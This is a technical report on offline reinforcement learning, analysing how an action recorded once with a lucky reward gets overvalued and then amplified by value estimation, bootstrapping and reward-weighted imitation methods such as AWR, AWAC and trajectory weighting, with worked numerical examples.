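# Amplification of Rare Demonstrated Actions through Value Estimation Error

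## Rare demonstrated actions and how offline learning uses them

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without letting it try new actions while it learns. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is usually chosen because gathering new experience is expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and can be dangerous in healthcare and autonomous driving. The record often consists of demonstrations, which are decisions made by people or earlier programs. A learner that copies them all will do about as well as the demonstrators did. Most methods try to do better by putting more weight on copying the actions that seem to have had the best results.

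Selective copying can turn a rare action into a frequent one because of a single misleading record. Suppose a demonstrator took an action once and the recorded reward was high because of luck, a mistake or deliberate tampering. A learner that weights actions by their estimated value may then take that action nearly every time. A rule against untried actions does not prevent this, since the action occurs in the demonstrations.

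### Terms and symbols

A state, s, is the situation at the moment of a decision, and an action, a, is one of the choices available in that state. A reward, r, is a numerical score for what followed. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

The behaviour policy, β(a|s), is the distribution of actions that produced the demonstrations. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the data may come from a near-optimal policy, a mediocre one, or a mixture of policies from several human operators. In a mixture, an action with a low β may be something one operator does regularly or a mistake that all of them make occasionally.

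The support is the set of actions that the behaviour policy β can produce. Xiao and colleagues include every action with β(a|s) above zero. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) requires β(a|s) to exceed a threshold ε, so a high enough ε excludes actions that demonstrators took. The learner never observes β directly, but it can estimate β from the count N(s,a), the number of times the dataset records action a in state s. A count of zero does not prove that an action lies outside the support. For example, an action with probability 0.001 is missing from about 37% of datasets with 1,000 decisions in that state. In this report, "rare action" means an action inside the support with a very low count, typically one.

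The value estimate, Q(s,a), is the learner's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. When one decision leads to another, the learner usually computes Q(s,a) by adding the recorded reward to its own estimate for the next state, so an error in the estimate for a later state can spread to the estimates for earlier ones. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions in that state, weighted by how often a policy takes them. The advantage is Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Most papers write it A(s,a), but this report uses A to name an action.

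Temperature, τ, sets how sharply a method favours actions with higher estimates. Xiao and colleagues describe a common formula in which the new policy is proportional to β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ). If two equally common actions have estimates that differ by 0.5, the one with the higher estimate becomes about 1.6 times as probable as the other at τ = 1, and about 148 times as probable at τ = 0.1. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) write the same formula with the advantage in place of Q and a multiplier h in place of 1/τ. Using the advantage instead of Q doesn't change the policy, because V(s) is the same for every action in a state and cancels.

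### Never seen, seen once, seen often

Most research on offline learning focuses on actions that never appear in the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for errors in the estimated values of these actions. A neural network trained on recorded actions also outputs values for unrecorded ones, but the data don't constrain those values to be accurate. The learner then picks the action with the highest estimated value, which tends to be the unseen action the network overrates most. An offline learner cannot correct the estimate by trying the action and seeing a poor result, as a learner that could act would.

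Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe the effect can be with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, they trained two agents side by side for a million steps on the same data, which only one of them collected. The agent that collected no data did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, they trained an agent on a million transitions from an expert. It soon began choosing actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. Their remedy, the batch-constrained rule, allows an action in a state only if the dataset contains that pair.

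An action with a count of one passes this test. Estimating its value involves no extrapolation in the ordinary sense, because the learner fits a recorded outcome, but that one outcome stands in for a whole distribution. According to Fujimoto and colleagues' analysis, a single transition is enough to evaluate an action exactly in a deterministic environment, while in a stochastic one the learner may need infinitely many. They list the shortage of samples among the causes of extrapolation error, under the heading of model bias, so their term is broader than its name suggests. But their proof that the batch-constrained rule removes the error covers only deterministic environments. When outcomes vary, the rule still admits an action that was taken only once, although it excludes actions that were never taken.

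Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, separate the two sources of error more clearly. They study what they call naïve algorithms, which treat a limited dataset as a fully accurate picture of the environment. Such algorithms overestimate some policies and then select them. This would happen even with a plain table of averages, without function approximation, which uses a network or similar method to supply values where the data are thin.

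When an action appears many times in the data, the average of its observed rewards is reliable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean of 999 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.016, which is too small to reverse a large difference between two actions.

Several papers treat actions that never appear in the dataset and actions that appear only once as a single category. Su (2021), in *The Least Restriction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defines rare actions as those that are missing or appear only a few times, and writes that their values stay at their random initial values. This is true of missing actions, but an action that appears once is updated towards whatever outcome was recorded. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise groups a behaviour probability of zero with one that is "too small". A threshold on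 β can exclude both kinds of action, which may be why the distinction has seemed unimportant, but it matters once the threshold is low enough to admit a rare action.

Mao and colleagues make the opposite simplification. They use advantages to decide how far around each recorded action their learner may search, and they argue that errors in those advantages typically don't matter because estimates for state-action pairs in the dataset are "relatively reliable" and the method needs only a qualitative ranking. This assumption seems fair for most of a dataset, but it is weakest for actions that appear only once, where the ranking itself can be reversed.

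### One state and a thousand demonstrations

A small example with one state and one decision shows the reversal. Nothing follows the decision, so an action's value is its average reward. The dataset holds 1,000 demonstrations. In 999 of them, the demonstrators took action A, which always pays 0.5. In the other, a demonstrator took action B and it paid 1. B actually pays 1 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The payoffs come from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which uses them to show how picking the action with the best recorded average goes wrong. For simplicity, β matches the recorded shares exactly.

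| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Count, N(s,a) | 999 | 1 |
| Behaviour policy, β(a\|s) | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Value estimate, Q(s,a) | 0.5 | 1 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Estimated advantage | −0.0005 | +0.4995 |
| True advantage | +0.00025 | −0.24975 |

The estimated state value is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005, which gives both actions estimated advantages with the wrong sign. B's estimated value is twice A's, although its true value is half of A's. An estimate that simply repeats B's record could not have been right, because B's true value is 0.25 and a single draw can only be 0 or 1.

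The harm from the error depends on how often the learner then takes B. The amplification factor measures this as the learned policy's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's, π(a|s)/β(a|s). A factor of 1 means faithful copying. In the example, B's factor can reach 1,000, when the learner takes B every time, but A's can never exceed about 1.001 because A's probability is already close to 1. If the learned policy stays within the behaviour policy's support, the β-weighted average of the factors is exactly 1, and any probability B gains must come from A.

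The learned policy's true expected reward is 0.5 − 0.25 · π(B|s), or 0.5 − 0.00025k, where k is B's amplification factor. The demonstrators' occasional use of B (k = 1) loses them a negligible 0.00025 per decision on average. The loss rises to 0.025 at k = 100 and to 0.25 at k = 1,000, which is half of A's expected reward.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use a quantity closely related to this factor. They divide the frequency with which a policy would visit a state and take an action by that pair's frequency in the data, and take the largest ratio. With a single state, each ratio is the amplification factor of one action. The maximum is about 1.001 for the policy that always takes A, which means the data cover that policy very well, and 1,000 for the policy that always takes B.

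B was observed only once (N = 1) and returned a reward of 1, so the learner estimates its value as 1 when the true value is 0.25. The learner computes a weight from that estimate, and in the exponential recipe B's weight is exp(0.5/τ) times A's. This weight raises B's probability above 0.001. If the single draw had returned 0, which happens three times in four, the estimate would have been too low and the weight would have lowered B's probability.

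The weight exp(Q/τ) is the same whether Q = 1 was estimated from one reward or a thousand. Rarity does enter through the multiplier β, which is a thousandth for B, but β is fixed, while the exponential grows without limit as the temperature τ falls.

### When the rare action is the best one

Rare actions can be the best in a dataset, because good demonstrators may be scarce. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving records, most of which come from average drivers and few from very good ones. Many offline methods penalise a policy for departing from the recorded actions. The penalty weights every record equally, so it mostly holds the policy to what average drivers do. The paper reports that leading algorithms, trained on data consisting mostly of poor runs, did not improve much on the average run in the data. Reweighting the records towards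 better behaviour raised performance significantly across 72 imbalanced datasets.

Buckman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a few expert runs are mixed with many random ones. Plain imitation would do well if trained only on the expert runs, but it gets worse as random runs are added, because the most frequent action may not be a good one. Choi and colleagues write more generally that keeping a learner close to the recorded behaviour can prevent useful improvements. On this view, a learner that avoids everything rare defeats the main purpose of using reinforcement learning, which is to do better than the people it learned from.

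*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023) goes further and claims that rare experiences are likely to come from expert policies. But that paper deals with imbalance across states, and it recommends staying close to what the demonstrators did in the rare ones. B is a rare action in a very common state, where staying close to the demonstrators means taking A.

The good driver also differs from B in leaving a record of whole trips, with many decisions and outcomes, whereas B left one payment. Hong and colleagues themselves add a penalty that keeps the reweighted data close to the original, because datasets often cover the possible states and actions poorly.

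Still, the objection applies to the example as it stands. The same 1,000 records could have come from a good version of B that always gives a reward of 1. A learner that refused this version would lose 0.5 on every decision, twice what a learner loses by adopting the bad version. Let p be the probability, after seeing the data, that B is the good version. Always taking B then earns p + 0.25(1 − p) on average, which beats A's 0.5 when p is above one third. A designer who knows that an expert supplied the record of B may reasonably put p well above that. If the records came from strangers, or from a system known to log rewards wrongly, one third is a high probability to assign on the evidence of a single reward.

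## Why an action seen once can look better than it is

The average of N independent rewards has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward, so halving the error takes four times as many records. B gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its σ is about 0.43, which is larger than the 0.25 difference between the true values of A and B. The table shows how more records of B would correct the estimate. The counts are odd so that B's average cannot tie with A's 0.5.

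| Count of B | Standard error of B's average | Chance that B's average beats A's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.3% |

These figures depend on knowing how B's rewards are distributed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder margin that holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. In the form that Jiang and Xie (2025) use in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, the average of n independent records lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.04 for A's 999 records and 1.36 for B's single record. The margin for B is wider than the whole range of possible rewards, so it can't rule out any value of B's true mean. B would need 30 records to bring the margin below 0.25.

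The learner can't detect this from B's record alone, because a single reward has no spread from which to estimate σ. A's 999 identical rewards are good evidence that A's payoff hardly varies.

### The optimizer's curse

B's estimate is unbiased. Across many datasets with one record of B, the estimate would be 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true value of 0.25. The bias enters when the learner chooses the option with the highest estimate, because an overestimated option is more likely to be chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

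Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options that are all worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the original article indicated. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives a disappointment of 0.54, instead of the 0.22 first published, when neighbouring true values differ by one standard deviation. The best option is then chosen 73% of the time. At a separation of three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. For comparison, B trails A by about 0.6 standard errors when it has one record and by 2.9 when it has 25.

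The more rare actions a dataset holds, the more likely it is that at least one will look better than it is. If there are m different actions like B, each with one record, the chance that at least one looks better than A is 1 − 0.75^m, which is 58% for three actions and 94% for ten. With ten, A still fills 990 of the 1,000 records. If a learner then chooses the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.97, while the action's true value will average about 0.26. If each of the ten had 25 records instead, the chance that any of them looked better than A would be about 3%.

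Buckman and colleagues prove a general bound on the loss from choosing by estimates. It has two parts:

loss ≤ min over x of [f(x\*) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

Here f(x) is the true value of option x, f̂(x) is its estimate and x\* is the best option. (The original splits the first part into two terms that add up to this.) One good option with an accurate estimate keeps the first part small. The second part is the largest overestimate of any option, so one estimate that is far too high can make it large. For A and B, the first part is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the second is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Their sum, 0.25, equals what the learner loses by taking B. The learner would have lost nothing by underestimating B.

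The options in this bound can also be whole policies. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes maximising estimated reward over policies as an example of the optimizer's curse. A policy chooses an action in every state, so it can include many rare actions. If each of 1,000 states had one rare action like B, about 250 of those actions would look better than the usual choice, and a learner that took the action with the highest estimate in each state would adopt all of them.

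Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks are usually close to their worst case. Bad policies greatly outnumber good ones, and a dataset of realistic size leaves most policies poorly evaluated, so a learner will probably overestimate some of them and select a bad one. As support, they cite the overestimation widely observed on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks. The argument is plausible, but it covers all policies, including those that use untried actions. Restricting the learner to recorded actions removes many policies, but if each of 1,000 states has one common and one rare recorded action, 2^1000 deterministic policies remain.

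Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of each estimate, based on what was plausible before seeing the data. Suppose a share g of rare actions always pay 1 and the rest behave like B. Among rare actions whose single recorded payoff is 1, the share of good ones is g/(g + 0.25(1 − g)). Such an action is preferable to A when this share exceeds one third, which requires g to be above one ninth. A designer should therefore take the action if they expect one rare action in five to be good, but not if they expect one in twenty.

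g can't be determined from single records. Suppose 1,000 rare actions have one record each, and 250 of those records show a reward of 1. Every action might give that reward a quarter of the time, or 250 actions might always give it and the other 750 never. Both possibilities fit the data equally well, and only actions with at least two records could help distinguish them. Without repeated records, the adjustment depends on outside knowledge of the demonstrators or the task.

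### Failure despite plentiful data on the best action

The payoffs for A and B come from Rashidinejad and colleagues, who formalise the failure in their Proposition 1. For any dataset size n of at least 500 and any loss ε below 0.3, there is a one-state problem in which the demonstrators take the best action about 91% of the time, but a learner that picks the action with the highest average recorded payoff loses at least ε in expectation.

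The proof constructs such a problem. When ε = 0.25, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others gives 0.525 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.2625. There are n³ actions, or 125 million when n is 500. The rare actions split the remaining 9% of the behaviour policy's probability equally.

There are so many rare actions that, with probability at least 99.8%, none appears in the dataset more than once. But the dataset contains many different ones. At n = 500, it has about 45 rare draws on average, and the probability of at least 20 is above 99.6%. Each draw has an even chance of having given a reward of 0.525, which is higher than the best action's 0.5. The chance that 20 such draws all gave zero reward is less than one in a million.

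The learner therefore picks a rare action at least 98% of the time and loses 0.2375 whenever it does. That gives an expected loss slightly below the intended 0.25, so the proof starts from a slightly larger ε to make up the difference.

The learner in the proposition always picks the action with the highest average, so a lucky rare action needs to beat the best one by only 0.025 here. A learner that gave nearly equal weight to actions with nearly equal estimates would do less damage on this problem.

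The loss stays constant as n grows because the number of actions grows too, so the proposition does not show that more data can never solve a fixed problem. If ten rare actions each had a probability of 0.001, a dataset of 25,000 decisions would contain about 25 records of each, and the average would rank most of them correctly. The construction is closer to tasks with very large or continuous action spaces, such as steering, where larger datasets keep adding actions that occur only once. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the failure by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as an action's count rises.

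### How bootstrapping spreads an inflated estimate

Computing one estimate from the next state's estimate is called bootstrapping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target used in Q-learning, a standard method, as

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The textbook warns that bootstrapping carries the overestimated values of untried actions backward. The same thing happens with a recorded action whose single reward was lucky.

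Suppose demonstrators reach the choice between A and B from an earlier state, where they can either continue to that choice or stop. Continuing gives no immediate reward, stopping gives a reward of 0.6, and γ is 0.9. Continuing is really worth 0.45 if the best action follows. Because B's estimate is 1, the learner values continuing at 0.9 and picks it. It then takes B and receives a discounted 0.225 on average, which is 0.375 less than it would have got by stopping. Counting demonstrations at the earlier state wouldn't reveal this mistake, because demonstrators may have continued 1,000 times while the estimate for continuing still depends on the single record of B.

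How much error spreads depends on how the target calculates the next state's value. If the learner averaged over the behaviour policy instead of taking the maximum, it would value the A-or-B state at 0.5005 and continuing at 0.45, and it would correctly stop. But averaging would also give little weight to a rare action that really was better.

When the target uses a maximum, random errors in different states don't cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this maximisation bias with a choice between stopping immediately for a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions. Rewards in that state are normally distributed with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so moving there is a mistake. If the dataset recorded ten of those actions once each, the highest of the ten rewards would average about 1.44, and moving there would usually look much better than stopping. More such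 states would add more overestimates and hardly any underestimates to offset them.

The effect is largest when the same state recurs. Suppose the choice between A and B repeats forever and γ is 0.99. Always taking A is worth 50 and always taking B is worth 25, but the learner values B at 100 because it applies the same lucky reward to every future step. The overestimate is 75, a hundred times the original error of 0.75. Jiang and Xie give the general form of this multiplication, in which the largest error in the values is at most the largest one-step error divided by 1 − γ. A one-step error is the gap between an estimate and the correct target computed from the learner's own next-state estimates.

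In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) write the same process as a recursion. The error in each estimate combines errors in the modelled outcome with the discounted errors of the estimates that follow it.

### What a neural network does with a single record

The examples so far keep a separate average for each action. A neural network instead computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so a record of one action also changes the estimates for similar actions and states. This can help with a rare action. If the dataset has many records of actions that resemble B and have the same true value, the network may pool them and pull B's estimate down towards 0.25.

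Pooling with the wrong records helps less. If B mostly resembles A, the network may blend B's reward of 1 with A's rewards of 0.5. This moves B's estimate toward 0.5 but not below it, however many of A's records are included, so B still looks better than A.

A large network can also memorise the record. If the dataset has a million records and training lasts a million steps with 256 records per step, training uses each record about 256 times. A flexible network can learn to reproduce many individual rewards with that much repetition, but repeated passes over one reward add no evidence about B.

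Memorising B's reward can inflate the estimates for other actions too. Mao and colleagues argue that searching close to the data keeps extrapolation under control, citing a bound, derived for very wide networks, on how far an unseen action's estimate can differ from that of a nearby recorded action. But if the recorded action's estimate is too high, the bound implies that its neighbours' estimates are close to a wrong value. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which raising the estimates around an overestimated unseen action may raise that action's estimate further. B's estimate is linked to its neighbours' in the same way, although B has one real reward in its training data.

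Little direct evidence shows how a network's error varies with the number of times an action appears in the data. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear regressions to different numbers of observations and found that the fitted line moved closer to the true one as they added observations. This confirms the ordinary statistical effect, but only in a simple model without bootstrapping.

*Policy Agnostic RL* (2024) compared neural value estimates with actual returns on a simulated kitchen task whose dataset contains optimal actions. An optimiser searched for the actions with the highest estimated value. At the start of further training, the predicted values of the chosen actions were much higher than the returns they earned. On a related dataset, a network without built-in limits on its output predicted large positive values although rewards were never positive. Because the search could reach actions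 outside the dataset, these results mix extrapolation error with the effect of low counts. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to group recorded actions by count, or by the amount of similar data nearby, and compare each group's predicted values with its actual returns.

### Whether estimates for recorded actions are reliable

Mao and colleagues regard estimates for recorded actions as relatively reliable, so they treat errors in the advantage as "typically not a concern" when their method sets how far to search around each action. The search distance is ε · exp(−α · Adv(s,a)), where ε is a base distance and α sets how strongly the advantage affects it. With α = 1, B's estimated advantage of +0.4995 gives a distance of 0.61ε, while its true advantage of −0.24975 would give 1.28ε. The learner therefore searches less than half as far around B as intended and may miss a better action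 nearby. This is a small error, so their reasoning is reasonable for setting a distance. It doesn't apply to the next step, where the learner looks for the highest value across all the neighbourhoods, because B is in its own neighbourhood at any distance.

The average error of the recorded estimates depends on how the errors are weighted. In the example, A's estimate is exact and B's is off by 0.75. Weighted by how often each action occurs in the data, the root-mean-square error is only 0.024, but for a policy that always takes B, it is 0.75. Jiang and Xie prove that moving from one distribution of actions to another multiplies the mean squared error by at most the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Here that ratio is B's amplification factor of 1,000, and the mean squared error grows by exactly that factor. A low average error on the dataset is therefore weak evidence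 that the estimates are accurate for a policy that concentrates on a rare action.

The claim holds well when each action has many records, or when the gaps between actions are large compared with the noise. It also holds for a single record if outcomes never vary and both the record and the next state's estimated value are accurate. It can hold for rare actions too if a network pools them with similar actions of similar value.

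Value estimates are unreliable when outcomes vary, counts are low and the learner selects for high estimates. Even then, a single record ranks B correctly below A three times in four, so the estimates may look "relatively reliable" across a whole dataset. But if all the rare actions are like B, every one that ranks above A is ranked wrongly, and the learner raises the probability of those actions.

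## How reward-weighted imitation raises the probability of a rare action

Reward-weighted imitation is supervised learning on the demonstrated actions that gives more weight to records with a higher return or estimated advantage. Some methods give each record a smooth weight, and others discard the records below a threshold. Depending on the method and its settings, the same single lucky record can leave B with a probability of 0.002 or 1.

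### The exponential weight

The most common weight is exponential. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive it from a compromise between two aims: a high expected advantage and closeness to the behaviour policy. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/β) over the new policy's actions. If each unit of divergence costs τ, the learner's problem in a single state is to maximise

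Σ π(a|s) · Adv(s,a) − τ · Σ π(a|s) · ln(π(a|s)/β(a|s))

over all policies whose probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

Adv(s,a) − τ · ln(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) − τ − λ = 0

Here λ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for the policy gives

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp(Adv(s,a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. (Peng and colleagues write β for the temperature and μ for the behaviour policy.)

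V(s) and Z(s) cancel in the ratio of two actions' probabilities:

π(B|s)/π(A|s) = β(B|s)/β(A|s) · exp((Q(s,B) − Q(s,A))/τ)

Overestimating B's value by d therefore multiplies B's odds by exp(d/τ). Halving the temperature τ squares this multiplier. In the example, where d is 0.75, it rises from about 1,800 at τ = 0.1 to about 3.3 million at τ = 0.05.

The learner can fit this policy without estimating β. It maximises the sum of exp(Adv(s,a)/τ) · ln π(a|s) over the records. With a single state, the best fit gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total weight. At τ = 0.1, B's one record weighs as much as 148 of A's 999 records, so B's probability is 148/(148 + 999), or about 0.13.

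| Temperature, τ | Weight of B's record relative to one of A's | π(B) | π(B) if the estimates were correct | True expected reward of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 | 0.4996 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | 0.497 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.13 | 0.00008 | 0.468 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 0.96 | 0.000007 | 0.261 |

Rarity gives little protection because it affects the temperature τ at which B reaches a probability of one half only through a logarithm. That threshold is 0.5/ln(999), or about 0.072. If B made up one record in a million, the threshold would be 0.036, so making B a thousand times rarer only halves it.

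Peng and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.05 in all their experiments. Their tasks have different reward scales, so the last row isn't a prediction for those tasks. Earlier methods had adjusted the temperature to keep the divergence within a chosen limit. With a fixed temperature, the estimates determine how far the policy moves from the demonstrations.

Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) uses the same exponential. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) describes it as taking the advantage from a learned Q network, whereas Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR) takes it from the return that followed each recorded action. If B is recorded only once and the network fits that record exactly, the two methods give B the same weight.

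The table applies to a policy that can give A and B separate probabilities. For continuous actions, many methods fit a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If A and B were steering angles of 0° and 10°, the weights at τ = 0.1 would centre the fit at 1.3°, which no demonstrator chose. Cetin and colleagues suggest that this averaging may cause poor results when the data have several peaks.

### Using the same estimates twice

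A learner can also reweight its own reweighted policy. If it uses the same estimates both times, the exponents add:

β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ) = β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/(τ/2))

Two rounds at a temperature of 0.1 thus have the same effect as one round at 0.05, so splitting one strong round into two weaker ones doesn't reduce the amplification. B's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.13 in the first round and to 0.96 in the second. Refitting the estimates between rounds wouldn't help here either, because the dataset still holds only one record of B.

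The effect of reweighting compounds across rounds only if each round starts from the policy the last one produced. AWAC, and AWR on a fixed dataset, reweight the original demonstrations at every update, so longer training alone does not lower their effective temperature.

Choi and colleagues study chains of policies in which each stage starts from the one before. They divide a total step T, which corresponds to 1/τ, into K equal stages. Under the exact exponential formula, K would make no difference, and any number of steps would stay on the same curve of policies. They prove that two steps can reach a point that no single step can, but they measure movement by ordinary squared distance, not with exponential weights. In their example, the learner minimises ½(x₁² + 2x₂²) starting from (1, 1). Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9), while a single step long enough to bring the first coordinate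 to 1/4 brings the second to 1/7.

The experiments by Choi and colleagues also depart from the exact formula, because their later stages penalise the distance between Gaussian policies. Longer AWR chains scored higher around T = 2.5 on data from the training history of a simulated hopping robot. On expert data for the hopping robot and for a running robot, however, longer chains collapsed at T = 1.5, while single-stage policies still did well.

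In a separate experiment with deterministic policies, Choi and colleagues compared two versions of a four-stage chain. One anchored every later stage to the first, and the other anchored each later stage to the one before it. The second version scored 0.73 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 10.6 points lower to 8.1 higher. Across tasks, the difference ranged from 32.8 points lower to 24.9 higher. In two runs on the running robot's expert data, the chain anchored to the first stage recovered from a bad second stage, while the other kept getting worse. A compounding error would look like this, but the experiment did not track action counts, so the cause could be something else.

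A bound in the same paper limits the damage from value errors to twice the largest error over the policies that the chain visits, however many stages there are. For A and B, the error in a policy's estimated value is 0.75 · π(B), which is 0.00075 for the demonstrators, 0.10 after one round at τ = 0.1 and 0.72 after two. The error grows because each round makes the policy more likely to choose B, the action whose value is badly estimated.

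Using value estimates to choose actions after training has a similar effect. Cetin and colleagues tested evaluation sampling, which draws 50 actions from the trained policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. If the policy gives B a probability of 0.13, 50 draws include B 99.9% of the time, and the procedure then takes it because its estimated value is highest. A faithful copy of the demonstrators would take B about 5% of the time. In their tests with large networks, evaluation sampling raised AWAC's score on a four-legged robot from 86.7 to 95.6 but lowered it on a humanoid from 88.3 to 78.6. They suggest that the humanoid data covered too few alternatives for reliable estimates. That explanation fits the example, but they did not test it by counting actions.

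### Why gambles gain from single-return weights

More records of B would correct its value estimate, but they would not fully correct AWR, because AWR computes each record's weight from that record's own return, not from B's average return. A record of B with a return of 1 gets a very large weight, while the weight of a record with a return of 0 can fall no lower than zero, so the records with a return of 1 count for far more.

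Suppose the dataset held a million decisions, with 1,000 of B, of which 250 paid 1. Leaving out V(s), the average weights at τ = 0.1 are

- for A, exp(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148
- for B, ¼ · exp(1/0.1) + ¾ · exp(0) ≈ 5,507

B's average weight is about 37 times A's, although its average reward is half of A's. The learner therefore raises B's probability from 0.001 to 0.036, whereas weights computed from the average rewards would have lowered it to 0.00008. At τ = 0.05, single-return weights raise it to 0.85. More data would not change these figures, because they already use B's true payoff rate.

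The bias shrinks toward zero as the temperature τ rises. B's average weight exceeds A's only when τ is below about 0.46, where exp(0.5/τ) is greater than 3. At τ = 1, B's average weight is 0.87 times A's, so the learner correctly makes B less likely, but not by as much as it should.

Single-return weights in effect replace an action's average return with τ · ln(average of exp(G/τ)), where G is the return of one record and τ is the temperature. When returns vary little compared with τ, this value is close to the mean return plus the variance divided by 2τ, so actions with more variable returns get a larger bonus, and the bonus grows as τ falls. At τ = 0.1, the full formula gives B a value of 0.86. As τ approaches zero, an action's value approaches its highest recorded return.

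Peng and colleagues acknowledge such a bias in an appendix. Their data come from a mixture of past policies, so the correct exponent would contain an average over those policies. To estimate that average, the learner would have to restart from the same state many times. They instead use the single return in the dataset, which they say gives a biased estimate but works well in practice. Their bias comes from variation between policies, but the algebra is the same when the variation comes from random rewards.

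Peng and colleagues' good results don't show that the bias is harmless for B. They tested on simulated robots and a lunar lander, where the physics is largely predictable and no action offers a small chance of a very large reward. They also usually replace the raw return with a blend of observed rewards and estimated later values, known as TD(λ), which reduces noise from later events. The blend doesn't reduce noise in the immediate reward, and in a one-decision problem it equals that reward.

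AWR was designed for learners that keep collecting data, but the bias can persist even for them. If each round used unlimited fresh data from only the latest policy, then at τ = 0.1 B's odds would grow 37-fold per round, and its probability would rise from 0.001 to 0.036, 0.58, and 0.98. AWR slows this growth by also training on older data. AWAC avoids the problem to the extent that its Q network learns the average reward, which requires many records of B. With only one record, AWAC still has the error described in the table above.

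### Weighting whole trajectories

A trajectory is a complete run of decisions, such as one car journey. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives each trajectory a weight proportional to exp(G/α), where G is its total return and α is a temperature. The learner samples training data according to these weights. A second version replaces G with G minus the average return from the same starting state, so that trajectories with easy starts gain no advantage.

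This method is useful when the rare demonstrations are the good ones. One test used walking-robot data made up of 95% random and 5% expert behaviour. On a scale where an expert scores 1, plain imitation scored 0.01 and imitation with the second kind of trajectory weight scored 1.03.

B's weight depends on the other returns in the dataset, because Hong and colleagues first rescale returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The A/B dataset contains only the returns 0.5 and 1, so the return in every record of A becomes 0 and B's becomes 1. At α = 0.1, one of the two values they used, B then makes up 96% of the training samples. B's share would be the same if its original return were 0.51, since that would also be rescaled to 1.

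Hong and colleagues designed the method to supply reweighted data to other offline algorithms, many of which penalise departures from the data. After the reweighting, B is the usual action in the data, so such a penalty would keep the policy close to B. But there is still only one real record of B. A standard measure of effective sample size, 1/Σw² for weights w that sum to 1, falls from 1,000 to about 1.1. Hong and colleagues' error bound depends on Σw², and they warn that the bound is not useful if a few trajectories receive most of the weight.

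They also warn that weighting by returns is biased when outcomes are random, and they prove their guarantee for deterministic environments where only the starting state can vary. Their counterexample resembles A and B. One action always gives a return of 0.6, and the other gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. A rule that keeps only returns above 0.8 keeps only the cases where the second action gave 1. The average return in the kept data is therefore 1, but a policy that copies those choices averages 0.5.

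Hong and colleagues tested whether randomness breaks the method in practice by running three simple control tasks in which a random action replaced the learner's choice 10% of the time. Both kinds of weight still beat uniform sampling. This is encouraging for ordinary noise, but the noise affected all choices alike and didn't make the outcome of one rare action more variable than the outcomes of the others.

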